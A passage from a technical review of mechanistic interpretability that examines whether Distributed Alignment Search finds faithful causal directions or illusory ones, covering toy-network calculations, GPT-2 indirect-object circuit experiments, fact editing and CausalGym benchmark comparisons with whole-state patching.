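Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the right answer. They use the read weights $(0, 2, 1)$ in place of $W_{out}$, so the row space is the line through $(0, 2, 1)$. The third unit splits into a null part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a row-space part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The inputs differ by $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ along the row-space part, so the patch adds $0.8 \times (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16)$ to the state. The output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so the third unit counts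 as an illusion under this test.

However, the result depends on the length of the row-space part. The patching formula replaces one coordinate of the state with the source's value only if the vector has length one. If the vector has length $s$, the coordinate moves $s^2$ of the way toward the source's value. The row-space part of the third unit has a squared length of 0.2, which equals the fraction of the effect that survives.

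The following calculation, which does not come from either paper, rescales the row-space part to length one, giving $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$. The inputs differ by $4/\sqrt5$ along it, so the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$. The output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$, so the third unit passes. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the subspace that $v_r$ spans, which implies length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, but add that rescaling would make the illusory effect look even larger. In the toy network, rescaling eliminates the drop.

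The same calculation is no help to Makelov and colleagues' example, because the illusory direction passes as well.

| Direction | Output, full direction | Output, row-space part unscaled | Output, row-space part at length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions fail without rescaling, the third unit by more, but both pass with it. The toy network has one output, so its row space is a line, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part once that part is rescaled to length one. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It may be informative in GPT-2 small, where the row space has 768 dimensions and different directions can have different row-space parts. If $v_r$ is exactly dormant, rescaling makes no difference because the inputs do not differ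 along it, whatever its length.

Passing the test is also weak reassurance, because a direction can have no disconnected part and still move something the model leaves idle. In the toy network, without rescaling, the only direction whose row-space part still gives the correct output of 5 is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$, which already lies in the row space. Patching along it sets the second unit to 1.6, a value that unit never takes in ordinary use.

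Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on their arithmetic. The states a network produces cover only part of the space, and in the toy network they all lie on the line through $(1, 0, 1)$. Nothing in training requires those states to avoid directions that later layers ignore, so some variation in the null space is normal, and a faithful direction may include some of it. Wu and colleagues agree that such effects will be common in MLPs that lie between communicating components. They describe this as a fact about the geometry of representations and deny that it is an illusion "in any useful sense". On their view, the toy network copies its input in more than one way, as in the sum $x - x + x$, where the two mixed directions contribute $x$ and $-x$ and the third unit contributes the final $x$.

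The choice between the labels "illusion" and "latent causal structure" matters less for the comparison with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than this disagreement suggests. Suppose a rotation changes the answer by moving the model's states along a direction in which they otherwise never vary. Learning that direction would do little to help an SAE reconstruct those states, so the SAE's lower score would be weak evidence that it had missed a variable the model uses.

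### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the toy network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked when patching a learned part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole. Their result holds even without an exactly disconnected direction, and it applies to the residual stream as well as MLPs.

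They measure the output by $z$, the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, for example "Japan" over "France". Let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the state, the vector that gives how fast $z$ changes as the state moves in each direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz take it halfway between the base and source states. To first order, which means treating $z$ as a linear function of the patched state, patching along a unit vector $d$ changes $z$ by

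$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta).$$

Patching the whole state changes $z$ by $w^\top\Delta$. If $d_1, \dots, d_D$ are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the state, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} e(d_j) = w^\top\Delta .$$

So the effects of the perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, for example, three perpendicular directions contribute $4$, $-4$ and $4$ to a total of $4$. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number, meaning that together they push the output back towards "France".

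Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. Let the inputs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so that only the first coordinate changes, and let the gradient be $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first coordinate, the direction of the variable. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at 22.5 degrees to each, has an effect of 1.207. It moves the state by about 0.854 along the first coordinate and 0.354 along the second. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the second coordinate back by 0.354 and has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has the largest effect, but it isolates the variable less well than the first coordinate does, because it also moves a coordinate that is the same in both inputs.

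If the gradient is instead $w = (0, 1)$, the output no longer responds to the first coordinate, and patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 1/2. Makelov and colleagues described this mixture of a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one. The effect they described is therefore the extreme case of a more general one, which appears whenever the change in the state and the gradient point in different directions.

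The size of the possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between those two vectors. For a single pair of inputs with $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the best direction is always the one halfway between them, and

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1 when the vectors are parallel, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. In the toy network the angle is about 72 degrees and the ratio is about 2.08. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the direction that maximizes the output would give about 9.3, well above the correct answer of 5. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ is less extreme and happens to give the correct answer, so a comparison with whole-state patching would show no excess.

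A rotation has to serve many pairs of inputs at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz handle this with the matrix

$$M = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The average effect of patching along $d$ is $d^\top M d$, and it can take any value between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of $M$. (The eigenvalues are the average effects along a particular set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of $M$.) The average effect of the whole state is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the largest effect of a $k$-dimensional subspace is the sum of the $k$ largest. If some eigenvalues are negative, a subspace that leaves out their eigenvectors can beat the whole.

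The network and the inputs fix this range, and the training objective determines where in it the learned direction falls. An objective that improves with any increase in the average effect selects the top of the range, while one that targets a particular effect selects a direction with that effect, if one exists. The cross-entropy loss of DAS is close to the first kind because it keeps falling as the probability of "Japan" rises, even after the patch has moved the output further than the real Tokyo state would. The loss has little further to fall once that probability is near one.

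An excess does not always occur. Suppose each of two pairs of inputs changes the state only along its own direction, which is also the direction that affects its answer. If the two directions are perpendicular and the pairs have equal effects, no single direction can achieve more than half of the average effect of the whole state. This may be relevant to the city benchmarks, where the answer can be any of many countries. One direction may have less effect there than the whole state, and an excess may appear only for a larger subspace.

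An excess also doesn't prove that the rotation is using an idle direction. The rest of the state might counteract the rotation's effect because it contains a real second feature that favours "France". A rotation that left this feature out would have a larger effect than the whole state, even without using an idle direction. The sum rule holds in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining what the remaining parts contain.

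The result is also only approximate outside the linear case. For example, a patch can change how much later positions attend to the site, which can change the output in ways the gradient does not predict. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements inside trained models, the learned direction exceeded the predicted maximum in many cases.

### What this means for masks and dictionaries

The residual stream seemed a safer place for DAS because almost all of it affects later layers. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small that affects no later component, and found none at the layer they studied. The first-order result weakens this protection because, for any one contrast between two answers, almost every dimension of the state is perpendicular to the gradient. Changes along those dimensions have no first-order effect on the contrast, even if other components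 use them for something else. A rotation trained in the residual stream can therefore combine a difference that barely affects the answer with a direction that affects it strongly. The geometry of the city benchmarks makes an inflated effect possible, but doesn't show that one occurred.

DAS has much more freedom to find such combinations than a learned mask does. In the toy network, a mask over the three units can swap any of eight subsets, each giving an output of 1 or 5, while a free direction can give any output from about −3.3 to 9.3. The mask's advantage depends on which fixed features it selects from, though. If they were $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ and the third unit, it could also produce −3 and 9.

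If a direction never varies in the data used to compute principal components, every component that does vary is perpendicular to it. Swapping any selection of components between two states from those data therefore leaves the value along the dormant direction exactly unchanged. This holds only if the direction doesn't vary at all in those data, and a direction that is idle on city prompts may well vary in a broader sample of text.

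A sparse autoencoder probably has similar, though looser, protection. Every state in the toy network is a multiple of $(1, 0, 1)$, so an SAE could reconstruct them all with one feature along that line, and the sparsity penalty would favour this solution. Swapping that feature is the same as patching the whole state. More generally, a feature that moved the state along a direction in which the states never vary would add to the reconstruction error, unless other features cancelled the movement. If two features were usually active together and cancelled along such a direction, a mask trained on the model's outputs could move the state along it by swapping one feature and leaving the other at its Paris value.

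Tanyel and Ayvaz's theorem applies to perpendicular parts of a state, so it does not limit how much an SAE mask could gain in this way. The directions in an SAE's dictionary are not perpendicular to one another, the encoder is non-linear, and the reconstruction error contains some of the state. The features' separate effects need not add up to the effect of the whole state. Whole-state patching at the same site is still a usable reference for an SAE mask, but the size of any excess has to be measured.

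## Experiments in a circuit whose workings are known

The geometry of patching allows a trained direction to act through a dormant pathway, but it doesn't establish whether a particular direction does. Testing that requires a task for which other evidence already shows which parts of the model perform it, such as indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS at two sites in this model, one that carries the relevant information and one that seems to play no part in the task. At each site, DAS found a direction with a sizeable effect.

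### How the circuit picks a name

On indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small predicts the name that occurs only once ("Mary" in the earlier example). In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this computation by intervening on whole components. They concluded that the model detects which name is repeated and predicts the other one.

Four "S-inhibition" attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name, which they copy into the last token's state. The model has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11.

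The signal has only two values, so a single direction could plausibly hold it. Suppose the base is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source is the same text with the first two names swapped. The correct answer to both is "Mary". In the base, the signal steers the name movers away from the second name, John. The source's signal should instead steer them away from the first name, Mary, so a successful patch makes them copy "John" and the model gives the wrong answer.

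Layer 8's MLP lies between the two groups of heads. Its input already contains the position signal, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP. The signal reaches the name movers through the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a dormant-pathway effect in this arrangement.

### Two trained directions at layer 8

Makelov and colleagues used several hundred pairs of prompts to train one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained each direction to maximise the logit of the name implied by the source prompt's word order relative to that of the other name. The test prompts used new names, objects and places and a new sentence template, so a direction that fit only the training prompts would fail.

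Their main measure compares the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" before the patch, $d$, with the same difference after it, $d'$:

$$\text{decrease} = 1 - \frac{d'}{d}.$$

On the test prompts, $d$ averages about 3.3, which makes the correct name about 27 times as probable as the wrong one. A decrease of 0% means the patch changed nothing, 100% means the two names have become equally probable, and anything higher means "John" is now the more probable name. The second measure is the share of answers that flip to the wrong name.

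| What the patch replaces | Logit-difference decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| **MLP, layer 8** | | |
| Whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of the DAS direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part of the DAS direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| **Residual stream after layer 8** | | |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
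| Part of the DAS direction that name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Remaining part of the DAS direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

In the MLP, the row space and null space are those of $W_{out}$. The residual stream has no such null space. As a substitute, Makelov and colleagues took the 192 of its 768 dimensions that three name mover heads read when computing where to attend, and treated the rest as disconnected. The gradient direction in the last row is the one that most strongly shifts those three heads' attention from one name to the other, and does not come from DAS.

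Patching the DAS direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference, although replacing the MLP's whole state slightly increases it. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminates most of the effect, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The null-space and row-space parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the geometry predicts for the strongest effect.

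Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the gradient direction. This contribution depends only weakly on the order of the names in ordinary runs, but strongly and in the opposite direction after the patch. The MLP can therefore send a position signal to the name movers, but it hardly does so on these prompts without an intervention.

Whether or not the original code rescaled the row-space part to length one, as disputed earlier, the MLP direction gets most of its effect from variation that $W_{out}$ discards, while the residual-stream direction gets most of its effect from variation that the name movers read. If the code did rescale the part, and if the output responds roughly linearly, multiplying the part's effect by its squared length gives the contribution it makes, through its own variation, to the full patch. For the MLP direction, this is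 $13.5 \times 0.75^2 \approx 7.6$ points, or 16% of the total effect. For the residual-stream direction, the part that the name movers read has a length of about 0.91, which gives about 106 points, or 75%. If the code did not rescale, the shares would be 29% and 91%.

A larger subspace does not remove the problem. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, DAS reached a decrease of 62% and flipped 13% of answers. Makelov and colleagues then split every basis vector into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200 dimensions they span. This subspace contains the original one, but patching it can no longer use variation in the null space to move the state along the row space. The decrease fell to 17%, and only 2% of answers flipped. In the residual stream, the same procedure barely changed the decrease, which was 190% before the split and 200% after it.

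### Why the residual-stream direction counts as faithful

Makelov and colleagues call the residual-stream direction faithful because it agrees with other evidence about the circuit. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.04. The gradient calculation uses the name movers' attention scores and needs no training on the model's answers, so the agreement is good evidence that DAS found something the name movers use.

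They also checked which components add to this direction in ordinary runs. Of the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads make contributions that depend on the order of the names. The direction therefore connects the heads that supply the position signal to the heads that use it. Patching the MLP direction pushes the residual stream along roughly the same line, but the MLP does not ordinarily contribute a position signal there, so the MLP direction fails this test.

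Their general argument for preferring the residual stream is that it is a bottleneck. Everything earlier layers computed at the last token passes through this one state, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. But the real signal can bypass an MLP while DAS builds a substitute inside it.

In the 2024 conference version, Makelov and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the residual-stream directions cannot be "causal but dormant". The position signal must pass through this bottleneck, but a direction trained there may not contain only that signal, since DAS can still mix in a dormant direction. The match with the gradient and the S-inhibition heads is stronger evidence that this particular direction is faithful.

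### The dispute over a 4% success rate

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same accuracies, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they interpret the 4% differently, as a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 small performs the task with about 92% accuracy, and DAS often scored much higher in their earlier work, such as roughly 85% for a reasoning task in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. They therefore argue that a researcher who judged DAS by accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction and not been misled by it.

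They also object to the logit-difference measure, because it can change a lot while behaviour stays the same. If a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, yet the answer is the same. This is a fair warning about ratios whose denominators can be close to zero. It is less damaging to the result in the MLP, because GPT-2 small strongly favours the correct name on these prompts. A 46.7% decrease from the average logit difference lowers the odds in favour of that name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The most probable name is usually still "Mary", but the model is much less confident of it.

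Makelov and colleagues reply that no single component should be expected to flip the model's prediction. Four heads supply the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so patching one contributor may change the odds without changing the prediction. Three components with effects as large as the MLP direction's would be enough to change it.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this answer. They trained a separate DAS direction on the output of each attention head in layer 8, and every head scored 0%. Wang and colleagues had identified two of these heads, 6 and 10, as sources of the position signal, but even together they scored under 20%. Accuracy reached its full level only when the site included nearly all the heads. By accuracy alone, then, a head that supplies part of the signal looks no more relevant than the MLP. A low score at one component can mean either that the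 variable is absent there or that the component carries only part of it.

That argument supports the measure, but it does not show that the MLP direction is an illusion, since a genuine partial contribution could also produce a 47% decrease. The case against the MLP direction depends on the comparisons with its row-space part and with the whole MLP. In Wu and colleagues' replication, DAS scored 4% on the MLP's hidden activations but 0% on the MLP's output, where $W_{out}$ has already removed the null-space variation. Makelov and colleagues' account predicts a higher score on the hidden activations, but a four-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence.

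Wu and colleagues' third objection concerns the evidence that the row-space part is dormant. Makelov and colleagues support this claim partly by showing that the two word orders are much further apart along the null-space part of the MLP direction than along the row-space part. Wu and colleagues reply that activations can correlate with a concept without having any causal effect, so plots of activations cannot establish what a model uses. This is true in general, but here the causal evidence comes from patching the parts separately, and the plots only help to explain the result.

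### Facts about landmarks, one pair at a time

The second experiment changed behaviour much more, with weaker training. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly. One pair might be the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the landmark's name, so that a patch from the Colosseum would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often changed the answer outright. Patching the whole MLP state, or only the row-space part of the direction, had a negligible effect.

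Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair and tested it on the same pair, so a direction could succeed by overfitting and would probably fail on any other fact. The training also constrains the direction very little. A causal model that simply returns the source's answer would fit the data perfectly without explaining how GPT-2 XL recalls locations.

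This objection seems correct for the benchmarks, which train on many examples and test on others. High success on a memorised pair is weak evidence of how often a properly trained rotation would go wrong. The experiment still shows that an output can change completely through variation that $W_{out}$ discards, so the mechanism can cause more flips than the small number seen in the indirect-object task.

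The experiment was also meant to explain a puzzle about fact editing, and training on one fact is less of a problem for that purpose. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, makes a model recall a different object for one fact by adding a rank-one matrix (the product of one column vector and one row vector) to a single MLP's $W_{out}$. Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that do not appear to store the fact.

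Makelov and colleagues prove that for any patch along one MLP direction, some rank-one edit changes the MLP's output at the patched token in exactly the same way. In tests, the edits and the patches had almost identical effects on the model's answers. The longer version of the paper also approximates ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. The match is close in layers 20 to 35, but removing the null-space part lowers the success score to below 0.001, out of a maximum of 1. A successful edit may therefore work by activating an idle pathway. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to change the fact, but it means the edit's success is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

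### What changed when a DAS author joined

The 2024 conference version, which Atticus Geiger co-wrote, has the same main results as the longer version, including every number in the table above, but its claims differ in emphasis. The longer version, which Geiger did not co-write, says that changing a model's behaviour and finding the features responsible for it are aims that "diverge". The conference version attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions, and its introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. That wording leaves more room for careful uses of DAS.

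The conference version also omits several parts of the longer one, which it calls the full version. It leaves out the extended defence of the logit-difference measure and of the word "illusion", as well as the experiments with 100-dimensional subspaces and with training on very few names. It keeps the argument about partial effects. Some of these omissions may only reflect a page limit. It is unclear which wording came first, so the differences do not show that anyone changed their mind.

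The paper's two versions define a flipped answer differently. In the longer version, an answer is flipped if the model predicts the wrong name. In the conference version, it is flipped if the wrong name becomes more probable than the correct one, even if a third word is more probable than both. The first definition is stricter, but both versions report the same percentages, so one of the two descriptions is probably inaccurate. The comparisons between the table's rows should hold under either definition.

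### What the circuit implies for the benchmarks

The effect in the MLP would barely change scores on the benchmarks where DAS has its clearest lead, because they intervene on the residual stream and mostly measure accuracy. In GPT-2 small, the MLP direction flips about 4% of answers, and a 100-dimensional subspace flips 13%. Shifting the odds without changing the top answer does not raise accuracy. MIB's version of the indirect-object task would count a partial effect, but it penalises overshooting, so a rotation would not score higher simply by having a larger effect.

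The residual-stream results are less favorable to DAS. Patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful flips 74.8% of answers, 20 points more than patching the whole state. Patching the gradient direction, which needed no training on the model's answers, flips 45.1%, fewer than patching the whole state. With 100 dimensions, DAS flips 89%. A direction can therefore match the known circuit well and still have a larger effect than the whole state when patched.

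The training objective may be part of the reason, because it always rewards a larger logit difference. To first order, the sum rule for perpendicular directions implies that the other 767 dimensions together push the output about 17 points back towards the correct name, so DAS benefits from leaving them unchanged. About three-quarters of the excess in logit difference disappears when the patch uses only the part of the direction that the three name movers read. The removed part could be helping by adding variation that these heads ignore, as in the MLP. It could also have a legitimate effect through other heads, which Makelov and colleagues suggest as a reason why the DAS direction outperforms the gradient. The table can't separate these two explanations.

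An excess of 20 points would matter. On RAVEL, 20 extra points on the Cause score would add 10 points to the Disentangle score, which is more than half of DAS's lead over SAE features.

But the figure may not apply to questions about cities. The indirect-object patch only has to reverse a preference between two names, whereas a city patch has to produce one particular country out of many. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test on GPT-2 small, the mask on neurons at layer 1 produced the intended country slightly more often than DAS did, which also left almost no room for an excess. DAS's advantage came from keeping the continent unchanged, which a stronger push towards the new country would not achieve by itself.

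## Comparing learned effects with patching the whole state

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, patching even a direction that matches the known mechanism flips the answer 20 percentage points more often than patching the whole state. In a 2026 preprint, Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for the same kind of excess across 90 tasks and fourteen models. They found it in nearly all tasks at the last state before the output, and at most sites in earlier layers. Most of it disappeared when they retrained the directions to match the effect of patching the whole state.

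### When the whole state is a fair reference

Whole-state patching involves no training, so optimizing a loss cannot inflate its effect. It replaces the whole state at a site with the state from the source run, and the resulting change in the answer shows what the network itself transmits through that site.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure each effect as a change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. They compare it with the total effect, the change from replacing the whole input. Patching the whole state at the last layer for the last token, which they call the readout, produces exactly the total effect, because the model computes its next word from that state alone. In earlier layers, the answer also depends on other tokens, and a patch at one token leaves those as they were in the base run. Patching the whole state there usually produces less than the total effect, but it can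 produce more. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and the verb of a short film review changed the log odds about 20% more than replacing the whole review did. The fair comparison for a trained direction in these earlier layers is therefore patching the whole state at the same site.

The comparison also requires a source input whose own answer is the desired one. This excludes RAVEL's language prompts and the questions about answer position in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the third is correct, while the source question labels them E to H and the second is correct. Swapping only the position should produce "B", which is not the answer to either question. A whole-state patch that worked perfectly would produce "F" and count as a failure, so a higher score for DAS than for the patch is not evidence of an excess effect.

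Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid the problem by building their RAVEL tasks from pairs that share a prompt but have different answers, such as a city in Asia and a city in Europe in a prompt about continents. Their results therefore cover only the half of RAVEL in which the answer should change, and don't show whether a patch preserves a city's other attributes.

### The ranking in CausalGym

A published benchmark already contained the puzzle. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks. In one of them, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method proposes a direction, and the experimenters patch the state along it from one run into the other. Let $y_b$ be the base's answer and $y_s$ the source's, with probabilities $p$ before the patch and $p'$ after it.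 Then

$$\text{score} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right).$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it multiplied the odds of the source's answer by about 2.7. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took a method's score at the part of the sentence where it did best, then averaged these scores over layers. They tested nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 400 training and 100 test examples per task.

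DAS had the highest average score in every model. In the 1-billion-parameter model it scored 10.7, against 3.7 for a linear probe, 3.2 for the difference between the two classes' average states, 2.1 for the first principal component and 0.03 for a random direction. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS finds the features with the greatest causal effect. They also suspected that much of its advantage came from access to the model's outputs during training, so they added control tasks with arbitrary labels to adjust for this.

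Whole-state patching appears only in their appendix, where they describe it as much more expressive than any of the methods they ranked. But it scores lower than DAS, averaging 1.4 against 3.9 in the 14-million-parameter model and 2.4 against 5.8 in the next size up. The gap is especially wide on one task, in which a model should continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", but prefer "never" if the sentence begins with "The". The smallest model gets this right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it had hardly any such behaviour for DAS to locate. Yet DAS scores 5.50 on the task, which multiplies the odds by about 245, while whole-state patching scores 0.10, which raises them by a tenth.

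Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the whole-state scores and found a median ratio of 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size. They also found that the released code swapped the base's and source's token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this and reran the five smallest models, the difference of averages and the probes rose to 96% to 100% of the whole-state score on those tasks, while DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times that score. So a single direction found without reference to the outputs can reproduce nearly all of the whole state's effect on these tasks, and only DAS, whose loss rewards a larger effect, consistently exceeds it.

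Finding better sites does not explain DAS's lead. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by rebuilding the benchmark's maps in six models and patching the whole state at the sites where DAS did best. This patching scored about as well there as at its own best sites.

Not every published score above the reference is reliable evidence of a real excess. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B, at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran their code from three random starts and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%. With fewer than 30 test prompts per model, sampling error could explain the excess over 100%.

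### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the objective causes the excess by training single directions at the readout with different losses from the same random starting points. One loss was the usual cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. Another was the squared difference between a patch's effect on each pair and that pair's total effect, which penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. Their tasks cover grammar, sentiment, RAVEL's attributes and indirect objects, and their models range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

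The comparison covers the 1,168 combinations of task and model that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive total effect. In 1,124 of these, a separate search found a direction whose effect exceeded the total effect, so an excess was possible. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of them. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect across the fourteen models. With squared error instead, the median distance from the total effect was 3.0%. Training ten times as long with cross-entropy raised the count only to 1,102, so stopping too early does not explain the excess.

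The exceptions also fit the explanation. In 27 of the 28, the base's answer was "ever", which the models already gave a probability well under 1%. Lowering such a small probability further barely reduces cross-entropy, though it would raise the log odds a good deal.

The effect is as clear on RAVEL's factual tasks as on the grammar tasks. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in all 255 RAVEL cases where an excess was possible, and its median effect over all RAVEL cases was 2.35 times the total effect. When Llama-3.2-3B had to name a city's language, the trained direction's effect exceeded the total effect on all 100 test pairs.

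The first-order theorem explains the size of these numbers. In tasks with two possible answers, the average change in the state and the direction the output responds to were typically about 80 degrees apart, so patching one direction can have more than three times the effect of patching the whole state.

A real second feature could produce the same pattern by pushing the output back towards the base's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one candidate, the noun itself. CausalGym's agreement pairs change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators", and the new noun might favour the old verb. When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still had a median of 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, about the same as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the cause in those tasks, but the cause could still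 be another feature that always accompanies the plural.

The indirect-object task with twenty names is closer to the city benchmarks, which also have many possible answers. On this task, cross-entropy DAS with one direction achieved only about a fifth of the total effect, and no single direction exceeded the total effect in any model. With 16 directions, DAS exceeded it in every case, by 13% to 60%. DAS can therefore still exceed the total effect when there are more possible answers, but in this task the excess was smaller and required a larger subspace.

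### Sites in earlier layers

Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions throughout six models of up to 1 billion parameters, using 78 tasks, every second layer and each part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 of the total effect. The proportion of sites with a significantly larger effect was at least 94% for the grammar tasks and 53% to 81% for RAVEL, indirect objects and sentiment. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on three grammar tasks.

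A whole-state patch can understate what a site does if the site works together with another site. To allow for this, the researchers also patched each site along with one other part of the sentence and measured how much the site added. They used this figure as the reference when it was larger on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded the reference at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, about a quarter of the total, DAS had a significant effect but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, so a researcher looking only for large effects would have ignored them. The median was 0.04 of the total effect, and nine in ten were below 0.43.

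At these sites, patching the learned directions succeeds where patching the whole state fails, which is the pattern Makelov and colleagues described. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not split the directions into disconnected and dormant parts, so they have not confirmed its cause. Two real features that cancel each other at a site could also produce this pattern. In that case the site might represent the variable, but the network would pass almost none of its effect on to the answer.

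The choice of target matters more in these layers than at the readout. Training with a squared error toward the total effect still produced a median excess of 0.09 of the total effect, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same loss with the effect of patching the whole state at each site as the target, the learned effects followed that target closely. The usual DAS loss trains the patch at every site to produce the source's full answer, although a site in a middle layer may contribute only a small part of it. This pushes the learned direction to supply the rest.

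Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even if the direction wasn't trained. Outside the indirect-object tasks, the difference of average states had 0.88 times the whole state's summed effect, and the average gradient of the output had 0.93 times. A direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the whole state's effect. Cross-entropy training tends to find such directions because they lower its loss.

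All of these measurements inside the network used single directions in base models. Huang and colleagues swapped subspaces of 32 to 2,048 directions, and these measurements don't show how large the excess would be for subspaces of that size at such sites.

### Drawing attention back to an old site

At the readout, a patch has a larger effect if it moves the final state further in the direction that favours the source's answer. In earlier layers, a patch can also change which tokens later layers copy information from. An attention head at the last token scores each earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. Each score depends partly on the state of the token being scored. If a token has a weight of 1%, raising its score by 4.6 raises its weight to about 50%.

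A trained direction can combine the difference between the inputs with a direction that raises this score. For the same geometric reason as before, patching along the combined direction can raise the score even if the full difference between the two states leaves it unchanged. The head then attends more to the patched token than it would in either unpatched run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt has a negative adjective and verb instead. At layer 10, patching the whole state of the verb moves the answer by only 0.09 of the total effect, because the model has already copied most of the sentiment to the last word. Patching only the DAS direction moves it by 0.86. When they fixed all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect also fell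 to 0.09.

The patch's effect depends on whether the source is negative or positive. In one training run, it increased attention to the verb when the source was negative. With a positive source, the same direction reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 of the total effect. A direction that simply represented the review's sentiment should work about equally well in both cases.

Across all sites in the six small models, fixing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of patching the whole state. At the 4,300 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, fixing attention removed 75% of the DAS effect. On RAVEL and the other tasks outside grammar, it typically removed only 19% to 30% of the DAS effect.

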